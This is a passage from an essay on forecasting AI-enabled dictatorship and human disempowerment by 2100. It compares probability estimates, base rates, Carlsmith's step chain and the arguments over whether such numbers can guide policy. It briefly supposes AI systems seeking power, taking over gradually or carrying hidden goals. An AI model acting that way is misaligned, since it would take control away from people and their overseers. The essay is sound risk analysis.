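Averaging the last column would not give the probability of any particular outcome. Some of the estimates can be converted to a common date and made unconditional, which makes them easier to compare.

### Converting the 23 percent and the 5 percent

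The 23 percent from nonplus holds only if superintelligence arrives this century and researchers solve alignment. To remove those conditions, multiply it by the chance that both hold. If superintelligence has an 80 percent chance, and alignment has a 60 percent chance of being solved if superintelligence arrives, the result is

0.23 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.11, or about 11 percent.

Both inputs are assumptions, and the resulting probability depends heavily on them. It is under 5 percent if superintelligence is given a 50 percent chance and alignment 40 percent, but over 17 percent if those chances are raised to 95 and 80 percent.

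The multiplication also sets the risk to zero in the 52 percent of cases where either condition fails. Zero is too low, because a small group might take over with AI short of superintelligence. If the chance of a takeover in those cases were 2 percent, the total would rise by about one percentage point.

The date, by contrast, is a reason to lower the estimate. The estimate includes cases where superintelligence arrives by 2100 but the small group takes control only later. If superintelligence arrived in 2095, the struggle for power might still be going on in 2100. So 11 percent is a reasonable unconditional version of the estimate, but it is probably a little high as a forecast for 2100.

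Caplan's 5 percent estimate, published in 2008, is unconditional but covers a thousand years. If the risk were the same in every year, the risk for the 92 years from 2008 to 2100 would be about 0.5 percent (5 percent × 92/1,000 = 0.46 percent).

Caplan does not assume an even spread and would presumably put the figure lower. Someone who accepts his total but thinks AI makes this century unusually dangerous should put it higher. If half of the 5 percent risk fell in the first hundred years, the risk by 2100 would be about 2.3 percent.

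After conversion, the first estimate is still more than twenty times Caplan's, but both could be right. Caplan's regime must be totalitarian and last a thousand years, while the small group in the first estimate could be kind, or could lose power after a century if someone else then took it. If one in twenty of these groups became a regime like Caplan's, the 11 percent estimate would imply a chance of roughly 0.5 percent for such a regime. The match would be a coincidence, however, because Caplan gave little weight to AI and based his number on the prospect of world government.

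### No good forecast of human disempowerment

No panel, survey or market has produced a good forecast of permanent human disempowerment in which people survive. The gap is widest for gradual disempowerment. Wildeford's 9 percent estimate is for a rogue AI, which gradual disempowerment does not require.

AI researchers gave extinction or disempowerment 10 percent, and the tournament's experts gave extinction 3 percent. The 7-point difference is not an estimate for disempowerment alone, because the forecasts came from different people, two years apart, and only the tournament's question ended in 2100.

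The subtraction could fail even if the same people had answered both questions on the same day, because medians do not subtract. Suppose three researchers give these probabilities:

| | Extinction | Disempowerment | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Second researcher | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Third researcher | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Median | 2% | 1% | 10% |

Subtracting the medians gives 8 percent for disempowerment, when the group's actual median is 1 percent.

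AI Impacts could collect a much better figure by asking its respondents for the two probabilities separately. Respondents would still need a definition of disempowerment. AI Impacts might ask whether, in 2100, the governments of the largest economies could switch off the AI systems that run their essential services and keep people fed while replacing those systems. Judges could disagree about a few countries, but they could at least investigate the answer, and forecasters could give a probability without deciding whether the resulting world was good or bad.

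## How such probabilities are made and how far they can be trusted

To estimate the probability of an outcome by 2100, forecasters count similar cases in the past, multiply the chances of the steps that lead to the outcome, or use their judgement. Nobody can yet test these methods on a permanent dictatorship or on human disempowerment, but there is some evidence about how well they work on other long-range questions.

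### Base rates

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing next year from the share of similar drivers who crashed last year. That share is a base rate, and the similar drivers are the reference class. For rule by a few, it isn't obvious which past cases count as similar.

A related question is whether democracy will still be common in 2100. A small group could hardly rule the world unchecked while the most powerful countries held free elections, so the end of democracy in those countries is nearly a precondition for such rule. It would not be enough by itself, because most dictatorships are neither totalitarian nor permanent.

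States first appeared about 5,000 years ago, and democracy has been common for only about the last 200 years. A few small ancient Greek states were fairly democratic for a couple of centuries, but that trend reversed. As von Knebel argues in *Tearing at the Seams?*, democracy is the exception in history and grew out of conditions that may not last. A forecaster who knew nothing else and picked one of those 5,000 years at random would put the probability that democracy was rare in that year at 96 percent.

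That is a poor way to predict the near future, because most countries keep the same kind of government from one year to the next. It may be better to look at other social trends that had already lasted two centuries. Some then disappeared, such as witch-hunting, which took off in Europe around 1500 and had almost vanished by the early 1700s. Others lasted far longer, such as Christianity, Islam and the Egyptian practice of mummifying the dead. Nobody has compiled a complete list, and historians are more likely to have written about the trends that lasted.

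Without such a list, a forecaster could fall back on the Lindy effect. One version of it gives a 40-year-old regime an even chance of lasting another 40 years. By the same rule, something 200 years old has a 73 percent chance of lasting another 74 years (200 ÷ 274) and a 17 percent chance of lasting another 1,000.

World government needs a different calculation because it has never existed. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The last 5,000 years contain 67 complete periods of 74 years, none of which produced a world government, so the rule gives 1/69, or 1.4 percent. But someone who thinks AGI makes earlier history irrelevant would count only periods with AGI. There have been none, so the rule gives 1/2.

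| Reference class | Event by 2100 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All years since the first states | Democracy is rare | 96% |
| Things that have lasted 200 years | Democracy stops being common | 27% |
| Countries rated Free in 2005 | A particular free country loses that status | About 40% |
| Periods of 74 years since the first states | One government rules the world | 1.4% |
| Periods of 74 years with AGI | One government rules the world | 50% |

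The last two rows are about the same event, yet one result is 35 times the other. The 50 percent is what the rule gives when there are no data, so it is not a serious forecast.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more hopeful. They argue in *Liberalism Forever* that writers who worry about AI and the far future underestimate the institutions that have steered liberal societies past similar predicted crises. A long record of false alarms is a good reason to be sceptical of the next one, but a base rate drawn from that record would also have to include the liberal societies that did collapse, such as Germany in 1933.

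Choosing between these classes requires a theory of why democracy spread. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that industry made elites less afraid of democracy. Voters can divide up a landowner's estate fairly easily, but dividing up a car factory would ruin it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial elites also benefited from educated workers and had more to fear from crowds in cities. If they are right, the last 200 years are a good guide to 2100 only as long as the economy needs people, and automation would make earlier centuries more relevant. A forecaster therefore has to take a side in the argument about AI before she can choose a reference class, so a base rate cannot settle that argument.

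### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster without good past cases can break an outcome into steps and estimate the probability of each. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Carlsmith, who was then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

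| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that is very capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
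| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the result of about 5 percent "highly-unstable". In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. Moderate changes to the steps can double the total, such as raising the two 40 percent steps to 57 percent each.

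The fifth row gives one of the few published estimates of permanent human disempowerment. But the estimate includes human extinction, and it covers only AI systems that seek power, so it leaves out gradual disempowerment.

As with the routes to rule by a few, small disagreements about the probability of each step can make a large difference to the total. If five steps each have a probability of 0.5, the probability of all five is 3 percent. At 0.7 per step it is 17 percent, and at 0.3 it is 0.2 percent. A forecaster who chose 0.7 and one who chose 0.3 might both describe every step as uncertain, but the first forecaster's total would be about 70 times the second's.

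A chain of multiplied probabilities can understate the risk because it describes only one route. Carlsmith says there are many other ways to worry about AI. Four independent routes to disaster with a 5 percent chance each would give a total of about 19 percent. Long chains also tend to give low totals because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Ten steps at 90 percent each multiply to about 35 percent, while at 99 percent each they multiply to about 90 percent.

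When steps affect one another, the chance that all of them happen can be higher or lower than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests. Suppose a president can seize power only if the army has obedient robots and the courts give in, and each has a 50 percent chance. Multiplying gives 25 percent. But if the judges would give in whenever the army had robots, the real chance is 50 percent. If the robots alarmed the judges into resisting, it might be 10 percent. Carlsmith's method allows for this by estimating each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, but this is hard in practice. To estimate his fifth step, a forecaster has to imagine a world where AI has just done a trillion dollars of damage and judge how frightened governments would be.

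A chain also overstates the risk if it leaves out a safeguard. If four independent safeguards each have a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 6.25 percent. A forecaster who forgot one would estimate 12.5 percent. For an AI-assisted coup, she might forget that soldiers could cut the power to a data centre, or that a rival company could expose the plot.

Writing out the steps is still useful because it helps two people find where they disagree. If they agree on everything except whether AI systems could keep power after taking it, they can focus on that question.

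### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

The third method relies on people's judgement. Research has found that some people consistently predict better than experts and that training helps, as fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* explains. But that research mostly concerns questions whose answers are known within a few years.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on longer periods. In 1988, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he asked 34 people the same question and whether the borders of particular countries would change. By 2022, the periods covered by all these forecasts had ended.

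The researchers mainly used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged a score of 0.034 on the nuclear questions, against 0.057 for everyone else (lower is better). When specialists put the chance above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. They spent only about a minute on each country. On the border questions, expertise gave no advantage, with specialists scoring 0.097 and the others 0.092. Accuracy also fell faster over time on the border questions than on the nuclear ones.

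This shows that forecasting 25 years ahead is possible for some subjects, but it is weak support for forecasts about AI in 2100. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, in what they call a placid period of history, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. AI changes quickly, and 2100 is three times as far away as their longest deadline. Also, only 4 of the forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists.

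They also found that most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10 percent chance over five years raised that figure too little for longer periods. A constant 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war, for example, becomes a 63 percent risk over a century. Similarly, someone who gives a world dictatorship a 10 percent chance of arising in every five-year period, provided none has arisen before, should put the chance of one arising by 2100 at 79 percent. If 79 percent seems absurd to her, either her five-year figure is too high or she expects the danger to pass.

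Finally, the 1997 group estimated the risk that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists gave 11 percent for the first 25 years and the others gave 18 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists earned better scores. But for the full hundred years, the specialists said 40 percent and the others 42 percent, so knowing who had been more accurate so far would not have helped anyone choose between their forecasts for 2097.

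Older forecasts are of limited help, partly because many were too imprecise to judge whether they came true. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by Luke Muehlhauser, includes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was quite good. But population is unusually easy to predict, since most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

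Some of the best-known AI forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. It included questions about the next few years as well as about extinction, so there is early evidence of how accurate its forecasters were. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. Both groups also underestimated how well AI would do on several standard tests.

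That is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' low extinction figures, which depended partly on AGI arriving late, but little reason to trust the high ones. A person can foresee that AI will do well at mathematics and still be wrong about whether it will seize power, or whether a president will use it to stay in office. The institute compared people's short-range accuracy with their estimates of existential risk and found no clear relationship.

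### Why nobody may be able to judge a forecast for 2100

Tetlock and colleagues recommend that a question pass a "clairvoyance test". Someone who could see the future should be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will a small group rule the world in 2100?" fails because the clairvoyant would need to ask how small the group must be, and whether a group that could overturn any law but never does counts as ruling. Even the researchers' own nuclear questions, which required an official declaration and a test explosion, led to arguments about when India qualified.

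Forecasters can define a question by something easy to measure, but then the answer may no longer matter. A Metaculus forecast that machines would match human intelligence before 2040 once stood at 96 percent. The question's rules defined this as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Similarly, a question about totalitarianism that counted only cancelled elections would miss a regime whose elections changed nothing.

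The reward for an accurate long-range forecast also comes too late, as it does in Manifold's markets for 2150. In 2022, Metaculus ran a 30-question tournament that asked, among other things, how many people would live in liberal democracies in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. It offered $8,000 for accurate one-year forecasts and another $8,000 for accurate three-year ones. For the later dates, it offered $4,000 for good comments instead. *the promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, an essay about another tournament, finds that the long-range forecasts in that tournament read more like opinion polls than predictions.

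One solution is to pay forecasters for predicting one another's answers. This method, called reciprocal scoring, worked about as well as ordinary scoring in a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies. It assumes that the best way to guess what other careful people will say is to think carefully about the question. But once a well-known tournament has published its median, copying that median may be easier.

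Forecasts can also change the likelihood of what they predict. If experts put the chance of an AI-assisted coup at 20 percent and this frightened governments into inspecting every military system, the chance might fall to 2 percent. If no coup then happened by 2100, that would not show that the experts had been wrong. A forecast could also raise the risk. A government told that its rival would probably use AI to dominate the world might start a secret project of its own, and so make domination by one of them more likely.

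It therefore matters whether a number already allows for people's response. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that Toby Ord's 10 percent assumes that humanity will make serious efforts to reduce the risk. Without those efforts, the risk would probably be far higher. A minister who read the 10 percent as the risk of doing nothing would underestimate how much her decisions matter. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for AI, because AI companies try to make their products controllable anyway, since customers want that. A reader of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter contrasted AI with asteroids, which arrive whatever people do.

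Another problem is that the judges might live under the regime in question. If a dictatorship controlled the world in 2100, it could order the moderators of a forecasting website to answer "no", or close the website. If AI systems had taken over gradually, they might be the ones compiling the statistics that a judge would need. Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy lists secret and untrustworthy information among the reasons that old forecasts are hard to check. The difficulty is greater here than for most subjects because the feared outcome would itself destroy the evidence. Honest judges are much more likely to survive if the pessimists were wrong, so the optimists' published record would look better than it deserved.

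Forecasters can reduce these problems by asking about smaller events that could happen sooner. In a project involving Tetlock, AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones. On rule by a few, forecasters could ask whether, by 2035, any government will have used armed robots to disperse its parliament. Courts and journalists in other countries could settle that question. But a good record on single countries would not prove that a forecaster understood how one group might come to rule every country.

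### The case against using these numbers

Some critics think governments should ignore such probabilities. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a government must give people reasons for restricting their freedom, and that a probability alone is not a reason. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, but they think all three are missing for existential risk from AI.

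They contrast the risk from AI with the risk from asteroids. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no similar record of small AI takeovers, and no physical laws for calculating how governments would respond to one.

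A track record does not help much either, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. If someone who had called every election correctly announced that aliens would land next year, few people would believe her. It is also hard to tell from forecasters' scores whether they exaggerate rare risks. Imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second rates a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would get the better logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

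They also suspect that the published numbers are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. When they republished the essay in AI as Normal Technology in 2026, under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that the estimates had become no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI.

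Their argument is strongest against precise numbers for extinction. It is weaker against forecasts of rule by a few, because history offers many coups, many elected leaders who entrenched themselves and several totalitarian states. These cases help in estimating the chances of the earlier steps, but not the chance that AI would make such a regime permanent. The problem with tiny probabilities also matters less here, since many estimates for these outcomes are between 1 and 25 percent. Suppose one forecaster gave 10 percent and another 20 percent for each of a series of similar events, and 10 percent was right. Only about 120 events would be needed for the first forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better logarithmic score. But there is no series of 120 attempts to rule the world with AI on which to test such forecasts.

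Two writers argued in the Breakthrough Journal in November 2026 that people should examine how a disaster would happen, and the assumptions behind any estimate, instead of comparing probabilities of doom. They claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating real environmental dangers from exaggerated ones. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and the useful remedies are less sweeping.

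They also think extinction is the wrong standard. They cite a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war might kill billions. Forecasts of futures that people survive avoid this mistake. Their main worry is that governments and criminals will misuse AI that has no will of its own, which is closer to rule by a few than to AI takeover. They are less convincing when they treat the attack on Hugging Face mainly as a product of a badly secured test, because companies will presumably make such mistakes again with more capable systems.

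### Decisions imply probabilities

The usual reply is that people can't avoid relying on probabilities, even if they don't write them down. Carlsmith accepts that thinking about distant decades is famously hard, but says our actions often express "bets" about the future even without explicit forecasts.

Suppose an inspection programme for military AI costs $20 billion. A government believes the programme would reduce the chance of a permanent world dictatorship by a tenth, and it values avoiding one at $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. If the chance without the programme is *p*, the expected benefit is *p* × 0.1 × $100 trillion, which equals the cost when *p* is 0.2 percent. If the government rejects the programme, it is acting as if *p* were below 0.2 percent, even if it has never estimated *p*.

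Stating a probability as a number lets other people challenge it. *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting company Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable and can be used alongside scenarios. Despite the author's affiliation, the point about accountability is sound for questions that will be answered soon, though it is much weaker for questions about 2100.

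Uncertainty also counts against confident reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know this if nobody could estimate the risk. They can reply that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable way for a democracy to decide who has to justify a policy, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller.

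The critics are right that decimals can mislead. "About 10 percent" can be an honest summary of someone's opinion, but "11.3 percent" suggests a measurement that nobody has made. *We’re all going to die?*, an essay by a political scientist, distinguishes risk, where past cases reveal the odds, from uncertainty, where there are no cases to work from. It accepts putting a number on an existential threat as long as everyone understands that the number expresses personal confidence, unlike the odds of a lottery.

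Multiplying such opinions by enormous losses is more dangerous. If a dictatorship could last for millions of years, some people will count the loss as almost unlimited, and then even a one-in-a-billion chance seems to outweigh every ordinary concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A tiny probability that nobody can estimate is a poor basis for policy, since the same reasoning could justify creating a world government to prevent a coup or banning one to prevent tyranny.

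### Ranges, scenarios and policies that hold up

A range often shows uncertainty more honestly than a single number, and it may be enough to make a decision. Someone who thinks the chance of a permanent world dictatorship is between 0.3 and 20 percent can support the $20 billion inspection programme without narrowing the range, because all of it is above the 0.2 percent at which the programme becomes worth its cost. Suppose that a long halt in AI development would cost $2 trillion and cut the chance in half. The halt would be worth its cost only if the chance were above 4 percent. That threshold lies inside the range, so it would be worth paying for better evidence or looking for a cheaper policy.

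People often make ranges too narrow. A range of 0.3 to 20 percent also doesn't show whether 1 percent is more plausible than 15, so two officials could accept the same range and still disagree about the halt.

Scenario planners describe several futures in detail and work out what they would do in each, rather than estimating how likely each one is. Harford retells a story, from a 1996 book by the planner Kees van der Heijden, about a large mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might well have been accurate, but the company had not seriously considered that people would do their computing on laptops and game consoles instead of mainframes.

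A government could make the same mistake with AI. It might correctly predict how many police robots it would own in 2050 without asking who could give them orders. If planners worked through a scenario in which a president ordered the robots to surround the supreme court, they would have to answer that question. They would also have to work out whether the robots should refuse, who could switch them off, and whether the judges would know whom to call.

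Scenarios can mislead too, because vivid details make a story more believable while making it less probable. "A president seizes power with police robots after a disputed election" cannot be more likely than "a president seizes power", though it may well feel more likely. Scenarios also don't show which future a government should spend the most money preparing for. Ten scenarios given equal space in a report can easily look equally probable.

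Another approach is to look for policies that do reasonably well in every scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The table applies this idea to three possible policies.

| Policy | If a small group is the main danger | If AI systems are the main danger | If neither is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts inspect military AI | They may find a secret loyalty | They may find unintended goals | It costs money and delays some purchases |
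| One authority controls all advanced AI | Plotters have a single target to capture | It could stop a dangerous race | It slows useful products |
| Essential services keep staff who can work without AI | More people can refuse orders | People can switch AI off more safely | Taxpayers fund work that AI could do more cheaply |

Inspection and spare staff work fairly well in all three columns. A single authority might be the best choice if AI systems are the main danger, but it could be disastrous if the main danger is a small group. A government that chose it would need to be fairly confident about which danger was greater.

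However, requiring a policy to help even if the risk is negligible is too strict. Fire insurance fails that test, because a family whose house never burns down would have been better off without it. The reader who asked Narayanan and Kapoor about uncertainty also suggested that policies should help if the risk turns out to be high. Cheap measures that help when the risk is negligible may not meet that requirement.

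Even if a policy works in every scenario, a government must still decide how much to spend on it. For example, a power company could keep 50 or 5,000 engineers who can run the grid by hand. Keeping 5,000 makes sense only if there is a real chance that the country will need to switch its AI off, so whoever sets the budget is still estimating that chance.
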